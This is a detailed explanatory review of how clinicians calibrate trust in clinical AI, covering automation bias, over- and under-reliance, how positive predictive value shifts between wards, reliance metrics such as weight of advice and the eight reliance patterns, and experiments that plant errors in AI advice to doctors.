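# Calibrating clinicians' trust in AI: reliance on machine outputs and monitoring for risk

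## What does it mean to trust a clinical AI the right amount?

Clinical AI is software that learns patterns from medical records or images and gives clinicians an output to act on, such as a mark on a scan, a risk score or a draft letter. Some of those outputs are wrong, so clinicians can err by following the software when it is wrong or by ignoring it when it is right. Trust calibration is the match between a clinician's trust in a system and the system's reliability. The idea is older than machine learning in hospitals and comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and the operators of industrial plants.

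In Germany's national breast screening programme, for example, two physicians read each mammogram independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a third (*Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*). The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, brought AI into that programme and covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The software labelled mammograms as normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and gave no prediction for the rest.

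Suppose a radiologist in such a programme reads a mammogram as normal and the software marks it as suspicious. If the woman has cancer and the radiologist dismisses the mark, the tumour may keep growing until her next invitation two years later. If she has no cancer and the radiologist defers to the software, she comes back for tests she did not need. When the radiologist instead sees a shadow and the software labels the image normal, deferring to the software if it is wrong means missing a cancer, and overruling it if it is right means unnecessary tests.

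Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, whether the result is a missed cancer or a needless recall. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, but nobody can fully meet that standard at the moment of deciding. Suppose software turns out to be right in 95 of every 100 disagreements with a radiologist, and she has no further evidence about any of them. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, her best policy is to follow the software every time, and she will still over-rely on it in five cases. To do better, she needs information of her own, such as an older mammogram, a scar she knows about, or a record of where the software tends to go wrong.

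### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Trust is an expectation that a system will perform well, while reliance is the act of using it, and a person's trust doesn't always match their reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that recent medical papers still build on, separates the two with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Clinicians' clicks can therefore be a misleading measure of their trust. A junior doctor may think little of a sepsis alert and still order antibiotics because the hospital's protocol requires it, while a consultant may think highly of the same alert and never open the screen that shows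 it.

Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of the user's trust against the system's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. They also want trust to have resolution, meaning that it changes when capability changes rather than only matching it on average. If a program is excellent on standard chest films and poor on films from portable machines, a doctor who trusts it about equally on both has poor resolution. Functional specificity means that trust matches the capability of each part of a system. For example, a radiologist might have good reason to trust the marks a program makes for fractures but not those it makes for nodules. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability over time and between situations, such as after the hospital replaces its scanner.

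Users can base their trust on performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) or purpose (why its designers built it). In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) apply these to medicine. Performance becomes diagnostic accuracy and robustness, process becomes adherence to established procedures and safeguards, and purpose becomes priority for the interests of patients and staff. Few clinicians can inspect the process inside a neural network, so their trust probably depends heavily on performance. This matters because trust with a single basis can be volatile, according to Lee and See's reading of the research.

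A trusting temperament does not seem to be the problem. Lee and See cite a laboratory experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. One surprising result is weak evidence, but it does count against simply telling staff to be more suspicious. Clinicians also can't safely rely on their own sense of being well calibrated. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* distinguishes users' perceived calibration from their actual calibration, since users can have high trust that poorly matches what the system can do.

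"Calibration" also has a second meaning in this field, which is easily confused with the first. Model calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. For example, among patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), about 20 in 100 should develop it. Because this is a property of the model, not its users, Wong and colleagues list it with the technical metrics, apart from the questionnaires and behavioural tests that researchers use on people. Either kind of calibration can fail without the other. Doctors may ignore a score with excellent model calibration, while a score that reports twice the true risk may do little harm if doctors know to halve it.

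### Where the errors come from

In a 1997 paper about automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Lee and See describe misuse by the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and disuse by paper-mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Wong and colleagues add medical cases: the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software failures caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily, and the many medication warnings that clinicians override.

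Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering how this affects human performance. The term fits hospitals fairly well. If a hospital switches on an alert when nobody is free to answer it, clinicians' good judgement at the bedside will not fix that mistake.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a trained operator might fail to catch a machine's error, using process plants and some examples from the flight deck. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor whether it is working. The operator cannot verify the computer's decisions in real time, because the computer considers more factors and works faster, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because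 human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should reject a decision.

She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log is a weak remedy, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Their own skills also fade from lack of use. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. In a later paper, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits her with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents.

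The problem of checking a machine that may be better than its checker applies fully to medicine, but the evidence on vigilance does not. Bainbridge drew on experiments in which even motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Radiologists with a stack of scans have a decision to make every few minutes, so we can't use the half-hour figure to judge how long they can stay attentive.

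Clinicians may fail to check an AI system properly because of automation bias or automation complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen et al., 2019) describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, perhaps handing over responsibility for the decision as well. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its risks warrant because it has usually worked, so that a clinician may not look for contrary evidence at all. The paper notes that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. Both bias and complacency lead to over-reliance, which can also follow from a careful judgement that happened to be wrong.

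### What the clinician sees, and what checking it takes

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs. The reviewing job varies a good deal across its three examples, which are a flag for lung cancer on a radiograph, a suggestion that a patient is at risk of sepsis, and a drafted message to a patient. In all three, the clinician is "the final filter", and AHRQ doubts that people review consistently enough for that role.

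An image finding is probably the easiest output to check when the software marks something, because a radiologist can look at the spot and compare it with an earlier scan. A "normal" label marks no spot, so checking it properly means reading the whole image, which is the work the hospital may have hoped to save. Yet automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, as Challen and colleagues note.

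A risk score or alert usually doesn't point to anything the clinician can see, so she has to examine the patient, repeat the vital signs, look at the blood results and check whether the inputs were complete. A poorly designed system may report a low risk simply because data are missing. Only outcomes counted over many patients can show whether the score is any good. One patient with a predicted risk of 20% who stays well is no evidence against it, and early treatment may have prevented the event that an alert predicted.

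A large language model, a program that generates text, can produce a list of possible diagnoses, a summary of a record or a draft letter. The clinician has to compare each statement with the record and with what she knows of medicine, and then look for what is missing, which is harder. AHRQ warns of hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact) and of functional fixedness, in which one plausible diagnosis keeps the clinician from considering less common alternatives. People also remember better what they have written themselves, so doctors who leave their notes to software may recall less about the patient. An explanation supplied with the output can't replace the clinician's own checks. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, notes that written explanations, like the coloured maps that accompany some image findings, tend to make a system seem more interpretable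 than it is.

### One alert on two wards

How much trust an output deserves depends on the patients as well as the software. An alert's sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom it fires, and its specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it stays off. A nurse who sees an alert, however, wants to know how likely that patient is to have the disease. This is the positive predictive value, the share of patients with an alert who have the disease.

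Suppose a hospital runs the same sepsis alert in intensive care and on a general ward, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both places. The counts below are illustrative.

| | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 20 |
| Sepsis, alert | 160 | 16 |
| Sepsis, no alert | 40 | 4 |
| No sepsis, alert | 80 | 98 |
| No sepsis, no alert | 720 | 882 |
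| Positive predictive value | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

In intensive care two alerts in three are true. On the general ward it is one in seven, because a tenth of a very large healthy group outnumbers four fifths of a very small sick one. The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × disease rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)].

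Overall accuracy does not show this difference. The alert is correct for 88% of patients in intensive care and 89.8% on the general ward, so it looks slightly better on the ward, where most of its alarms are false. The absence of an alert is more reliable on the ward, where about 1 in 220 patients without an alert has sepsis, compared with about 1 in 19 in intensive care. A doctor who moves from intensive care to the ward should therefore trust an alert less and the absence of one more.

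A high rate of overrides (decisions not to follow an AI output) is therefore not by itself a sign of under-reliance. A nurse on the general ward who overrides 98 of the 114 alerts has responded perfectly if those 98 were the false alarms. The danger is that she stops checking the alerts at all. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people being monitored. Human-factors researchers call the resulting disuse the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automated alerts, cites work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person with an alarm could outperform a person alone only when the false-alarm rate was relatively low.

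Screening is a harder setting than either ward. In the PRAIM study, screening with AI support detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, according to the review *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. If seven in 1,000 women had cancer, software as accurate as the alert in the table would correctly flag about six women and wrongly flag about 99.

The table also makes real systems look better than they are, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Challen and colleagues expect that a skin-cancer classifier trained on lesions that doctors had chosen to biopsy may do worse in the general population, where the lesions and the patients' risks are different.

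### Why monitoring belongs to the subject

The nurse on the general ward sees the false alarms one at a time over months, and may never hear about the four patients who had sepsis but no alert. She cannot work out these figures from her own experience, so someone has to collect and count the cases.

Measuring a system's accuracy once is not enough either, because its performance can change. Challen and colleagues describe a study of models for acute kidney injury in which false positives increased as the condition became less common. They also describe an eye-scan system that worked on images from one type of scanner but not another until its developers added a step to adjust for the difference. In PRAIM, the vendor could update the algorithms during the study, as would happen in any wider rollout, so a radiologist could learn the weaknesses of one version and then have to work with the next.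 The vendor monitored the predictions live throughout. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* (2026) treats trust as dependent on local evidence of performance and in need of periodic recalibration when adaptive or generative systems, or how people use them, change.

Some philosophers would not use the word trust for AI. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026) reports Hatherley's view that an algorithm can be reliable but not trustworthy, because it holds no commitments and so cannot betray anyone. The paper contrasts this with the account of Ferrario and colleagues, who define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring and control of what makes it reliable. That is close to what hospitals want from AI, since a clinician who rechecked everything would save no time. But the more clinicians trust a system in this sense, the less they will find out for themselves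 about whether it still deserves that trust. A radiologist can reasonably stop rereading the mammograms a system labels normal only while someone else keeps track of how many of them were cancers.

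## How is appropriate reliance measured?

To judge whether a radiologist relied on software appropriately, a researcher needs to know what she would have decided alone, what the software advised, what she finally decided and what the right answer was. Hospital records usually contain the advice and the final decision, and the right answer sometimes becomes known later. The records almost never contain her unaided judgement, because nobody asked her to record it. Study designs differ mainly in how they deal with that missing judgement.

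### Three study designs

In a human-first design, the clinician records a judgement, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes her answer. Comparing her two answers shows, for each case, whether she changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this kind of design. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people, so most of these methods were developed outside medicine.

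However, asking clinicians for a first judgement changes what they do next. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight had to commit to a provisional reading first. Those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 findings, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the radiologists who saw the flag from the start. The groups were small, but if a hospital plans to show the AI's output at once, a study that asks for a judgement first will probably understate how often the hospital's clinicians follow the AI.

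Showing the AI's output from the start is closer to how a lot of clinical software works, but researchers then can't tell what the clinician would have decided without it. If she and the software both report a fracture, she may have seen it for herself. Researchers can still randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the AI and compare the groups, but this shows only the average effect of the advice, not which decisions it changed. If the advice corrected ten diagnoses and introduced errors in ten others, accuracy would look the same in both groups.

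Fogliato and colleagues found a partial way around this. Their software flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold should have looked much alike apart from the flag. Among radiologists who saw the output from the start, the chance of reporting a finding rose by 24 percentage points at the threshold. Among those who had committed to a reading first, it rose by 11 points. Because this second group rarely changed their minds after seeing the output, part of the rise probably came from the images themselves, and the 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the flag's effect.

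In a vignette study with planted errors, researchers choose cases with known answers and control the advice doctors see, making some of it wrong. They can then give some doctors right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, and compare the groups' answers to measure the effect of the error. This works whether doctors see the advice before or after making their own judgement, and even a small study will contain enough errors to analyse. This design cannot show how many errors would get past clinicians in a hospital, where errors may be much rarer and a doctor can go back and examine the patient.

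### Belief, agreement and movement

A questionnaire measures trust, which is only loosely connected to reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), with questionnaire scores accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported lower reliance, while those who used the AI's explanations more reported higher reliance.

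An agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's output, can be high even when nobody relies on the AI. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* matched the software on 91% of findings when they saw its output at once and on 89% when they made their own reading first, but the software flagged only 11% of findings. Two readers who mark most findings absent will usually agree without consulting each other. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore adds a switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the advice after first disagreeing with it. It also restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to those initial disagreements, because cases where people agreed from the start give no clear sign of reliance.

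When the judgement is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the judgement moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the software puts it at 60%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the software's, so the weight is 0.25. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 4.) A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Neither is good or bad in itself, because the formula doesn't take the right answer into account. It also gives no result when her first estimate equals the advice.

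### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Once the correct answers are known in a human-first study, researchers can sort each case by whether the first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight possible combinations, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) call reliance patterns in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*.

Suppose clinicians judge 100 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with an AI. The counts below are invented. The traditional coding applies the usual definition of appropriate reliance to all eight patterns. The disagreement-only coding comes from Schemmer and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis found each coding in 10 of their 22 experiments.

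| First, AI, final | Cases | What happened | Traditional coding | Disagreement-only coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 58 | Both right, answer kept | Appropriate reliance | No label |
| 110 | 0 | Both right, answer spoiled | Under-reliance | No label |
| 101 | 8 | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| 100 | 4 | Wrong advice followed | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
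| 011 | 9 | Right advice followed | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| 010 | 13 | Right advice rejected | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Both wrong, answer corrected | Appropriate reliance | No label |
| 000 | 8 | Both wrong, answer kept | Over-reliance | No label |

The clinicians were right in 70 cases at first and 75 at the end, so the AI helped them. The AI alone was right in 80, so they would have done better by copying it every time.

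Participants were initially right in 12 cases where the advice was wrong, and they followed the advice in 4 of them (33%). They were initially wrong in 22 cases where the advice was right, and they rejected it in 13 of them (59%). *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes two measures from Schemmer and colleagues that report the successes instead. Relative self-reliance is how often people reject wrong advice when they were initially right, here 8 of 12 cases (67%). Relative AI reliance is how often they adopt right advice when they were initially wrong, here 9 of 22 cases (41%).

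When the clinicians and the AI disagreed, the clinicians followed the AI 41% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. They followed it in 13 of 34 disagreements, and it was right in 9 of those 13. If they had picked 13 disagreements at random, the AI would have been right in about 8.4 of them on average.

The traditional coding hides this. It labels reliance appropriate when the final answer was right, so these clinicians score 75%, the same as their accuracy. It also counts the eight cases where everyone was wrong as over-reliance, which makes 12 cases of over-reliance and 13 of under-reliance, so the two problems look about equal. If only disagreements count, there are 4 cases of over-reliance and 13 of under-reliance, and under-reliance looks like the main problem.

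A traditional score can also rise when people follow the AI more. Clinicians who copied the AI every time would score 80% here while missing all its errors. Something like this happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations to the advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants who received wrong advice correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help participants tell right advice from wrong.

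### A score that depends on confidence

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) uses the same eight patterns in a study of AI as a second opinion. Deference is the share of disagreements in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer (13 of 34, or 38%, in the example), and determination is the share in which she keeps her own (21 of 34, or 62%). The paper uses the older terms misuse for pattern 100 and disuse for pattern 010.

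Their score for appropriate reliance includes the agreements too, but only if the clinician's confidence moves the right way:

appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111 with higher confidence + 000 with lower confidence) ÷ all cases.

The confidence rule comes from an earlier paper by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, *Five Degrees of Separation*. The idea behind it is sensible, because when the AI's advice matches a doctor's diagnosis, she has no reason to change it, and a change in her confidence may be the only visible sign that the advice affected her.

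But the rule has a large effect on the score. In the example, 17 of the 34 disagreements ended well, and the other 66 cases were agreements. If nobody's confidence moved, the score is 17 out of 100, or 0.17. With the same diagnoses, the score is 0.83 if confidence rose in all 58 cases where both were right and fell in all eight where both were wrong. If we leave out the agreements, the score is 17 out of 34, or 0.50. On the scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, 0.17 is "insufficient", 0.50 is "very good" and 0.83 is "excellent".

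It is also doubtful that confidence should fall whenever the clinician and the AI are both wrong. When the clinicians in the example agree with the AI, they are right in 58 of 66 cases (88%), compared with 70% before they saw its advice. A sensible clinician would therefore become more confident every time the AI agreed with her. She would then score 0.75, losing eight points for failing to doubt answers that she had no particular reason to doubt. Participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6, so a doctor who is right and already at 6 cannot raise her rating, and her case counts against her.

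The paper adds two measures of bias. It calculates automation bias as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of pattern 100 (giving in to wrong advice) to the odds of pattern 101 (holding firm). Self-anchoring bias is the same calculation for rejecting right advice (010) and accepting it (011). In the example, automation bias is −0.74 and self-anchoring bias is 0.41. An automation bias of zero means that people give in as often as they hold firm, so a negative value means only that they give in less often. The clinicians in the example still abandoned a third of the right answers that the AI contradicted.

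### Six diagnostic settings

Cabitza and colleagues pooled results from more than 300 medical professionals in six settings. Everyone gave a first diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80% for the knee scans and the three endoscopy studies and at 78% for the spinal X-rays.

| Setting | Participants | Cases | Deference | Self-anchoring bias | Appropriate reliance |
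|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | 120 | 0.13 | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 orthopaedic specialists | 12 | 0.44 | −1.30 | 0.39 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 medical professionals | 20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Bleeding on colonoscopy videos | 274 across the three endoscopy studies | 30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | As above | 30 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
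| Grading of ulcerative colitis | As above | 30 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Pooled appropriate reliance was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.33), which the authors class as poor. Pooled deference was also 0.28, so participants kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI. The authors conclude that disuse is more common and more consequential than misuse.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for some of its other pooled results. The gain in accuracy is 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the text. Automation bias is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table, and self-anchoring bias is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table. The direction of each effect is the same in both places, so the discrepancies don't change the main conclusions, but anyone quoting these figures should say which part of the paper they come from.

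Cabitza and colleagues report that the AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27% of cases, so even perfect handling of every disagreement would have contributed only about 0.27 to the score. Anything above that had to come almost entirely from changes in confidence. The score of 0.28 therefore doesn't mean that clinicians handled only 28% of disagreements well. A low score could mean either that they handled disagreements badly or that their confidence didn't change when the AI agreed with them.

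The finding about disuse is more persuasive, though the evidence is uneven. The text describes disuse in every setting except the spinal X-rays, but in the table the confidence intervals for the heart tracings and the colonoscopy videos include zero, so three of the six settings show a clear effect. Keeping a first opinion was also often reasonable, since the AI was less accurate than the average participant for the spinal X-rays and the colitis grading. Accuracy still improved in both of those settings.

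The study design is a larger worry, because participants in all six settings gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues had earlier found that radiologists who commit to an answer seldom change it. The procedure therefore probably caused some of the disuse, and a hospital that shows the AI's output from the start might see less disuse and more misuse.

### Following too seldom, or in the wrong cases

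The clinicians in the 100-case example did better with the AI than alone, but worse than the AI by itself. This result is common, and Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers tend to draw contradictory conclusions from it. Doing worse than the AI suggests that people followed it too little. But when researchers look for why accuracy was lost, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they followed it too much.

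One approach separates how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. In this approach, reliance is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. The appropriate level is the share a decision-maker would choose if she had the same information and used it perfectly.

In the example, always using the source that was more accurate overall would give 80 right answers. Someone who always knew whether to believe the clinician or the AI would get 92, because both were wrong in eight cases. If that person could follow the AI in only 13 disagreements, as the clinicians did, she would choose 13 where the AI was right, keep the clinician's answer in all 12 where the clinician was right, and get 83. The clinicians got 75, which was 17 below the best possible result. Nine of those 17 were lost because they followed the AI too seldom, and eight because they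 followed it in the wrong cases.

The split depends on what clinicians could have known. To score 92, they would need something in each case to show whether they or the AI was right. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of calculation as an upper bound. If nothing in the cases showed who was right, the best policy would be to follow the AI in all 34 disagreements, for a score of 80.

The approach changes the reading of some well-known experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school entrance test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to be more sceptical in general would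 hardly have helped. In a second experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was consistently better at it. Even someone who chose perfectly between the AI's judgements and the human ones would have gained little from the human ones, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

### Objections to the measures

Studies often treat trust and reliance as the same thing. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. By that measure, a junior doctor who obeys a sepsis alert only because the protocol requires it would seem to trust the AI.

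Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, asked three physicians to rank three AI models' answers from best to worst on 315 cases taken from examinations, textbooks and similar sources. The paper calls these rankings "behavioral trust" and counts ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, which happened with 23.9% of the main model's wrong answers. But the physicians treated nobody and made no diagnoses of their own. They also had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong. The figure is therefore some evidence of which answers physicians find convincing, but weak evidence of what they would do with a patient.

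Benk and Sokol's deeper objection is that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a decision with fixed goals and options. They likewise argue that Guo and colleagues' framework works only once the decision problem is settled. These conditions seem easy to meet when the task is to find a fracture on an X-ray. They are harder to meet when a frail patient has to choose between a risky operation and none, because an accurate prediction of her survival does not settle what she should do. Even in imaging, the right answer can be uncertain. *Who Goes First?* counted a finding as present if at least half of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had reported it, and agreement among those experts was weak.

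*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that measures of trust, reliance and task performance miss other ways AI can be valuable to clinicians, and calls for more realistic studies. Campagner (2026) also wants to go beyond counting agreement, using measures of influence that account for the user's expertise, role and confidence. These are fair criticisms of reliance as a measure of whether a system is worth having, but evaluators still need to know whether clinicians catch its errors.

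Planted errors raise a more practical problem, because they are usually far more common than the errors of a good system in use. The simulated AI in *Calibrating Reliance* was wrong about one time in five. The real tool in *Who Goes First?* was wrong on 6% of findings, even though the researchers had favoured X-rays on which experts disagreed. (Some systems do err constantly. Most of the sepsis alerts on the general ward in the earlier example were false.)

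The AI's error rate affects which kind of mistake looks more important. In the 100 cases, the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and clinicians rejected good advice 13 times and accepted bad advice four times. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time and clinicians behaved exactly as before, then in 1,000 cases they would reject right advice about 159 times and give up a right answer for wrong advice about four times. Under-reliance would look like almost the whole problem, although one of those four mistakes could be a missed cancer. The figure of four also assumes that clinicians stay as alert when the AI is wrong once in 50 cases as when it is wrong once in five, but they would probably be less alert.

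## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice or reject right advice?

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on large language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations, while the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases for the other half.

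Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

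Those averages understate the effect of planted errors, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with errors. Wrong advice would then have lowered their accuracy by about 29 percentage points, though they still got most of those cases right. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

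No group in the trial worked without AI, so the doctors who scored 73.3% may have done better or worse than they would have alone. The result measures how much errors in the AI advice lowered scores, not the overall effect of using AI. The trial also had no untrained group, so although the course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice, it may have helped somewhat.

An earlier study did include a baseline without AI. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) showed hospital clinicians in 13 US states nine cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were in each. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and 75.9% with a standard model's predictions. Accuracy fell to 61.7% with a model that the researchers had made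 systematically biased, and adding explanations to the biased predictions made no significant difference.

The biased model's predictions therefore did about four times as much harm (11.3 points) as the standard model's did good (2.9 points). If a tool behaved like the biased model for more than about a fifth of patients and like the standard model for the rest, these clinicians would have done better without it. The ratio would differ for a better model or for harder cases, where clinicians have more to gain.

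### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect as wrong advice from AI. This is a serious objection to the words "automation bias" in the trial's title. The trial compared good and bad advice from the same machine, so it could not show that doctors defer more to a machine than to a person. To test the objection, researchers need to give doctors the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either a machine or a person.

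In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians diagnosed chest X-rays and rated the advice they were given. Human experts wrote all the advice, some of it deliberately inaccurate, but the researchers told physicians that some of it came from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly worse, whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it. The experiment had only eight cases, and *Do as AI say* acknowledges that its sample leaned towards less experienced physicians and that a web-based test can't reproduce the risk of a real decision or a conversation between doctors.

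*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, also cites two in which clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. So doctors are probably not especially inclined to trust machines. Hospitals still have reason to worry, because a faulty model can repeat its mistake for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the people she talks to. A colleague's advice can also be easier to judge, since doctors can ask her how sure she is and may know from experience which subjects she is weak on.

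### When outcomes contradict the software

Doctors in these experiments never found out how their patients fared. In practice they sometimes do, and they might then lose trust in a system whose predictions keep failing. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 people who identified themselves as doctors on an online survey platform. Each treated 60 imaginary patients who had a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

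The labels had no bearing on whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

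| Experiment | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions helped make the labels look right. A doctor who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients recover and about 48% of the others, because she gave the first group the drug more often. She could have found the error by comparing only the patients she had treated, about 27 in one group and 17 in the other. But with so few patients, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 14 points or more in about a third of sessions, so one doctor's results were fairly weak evidence against the label.

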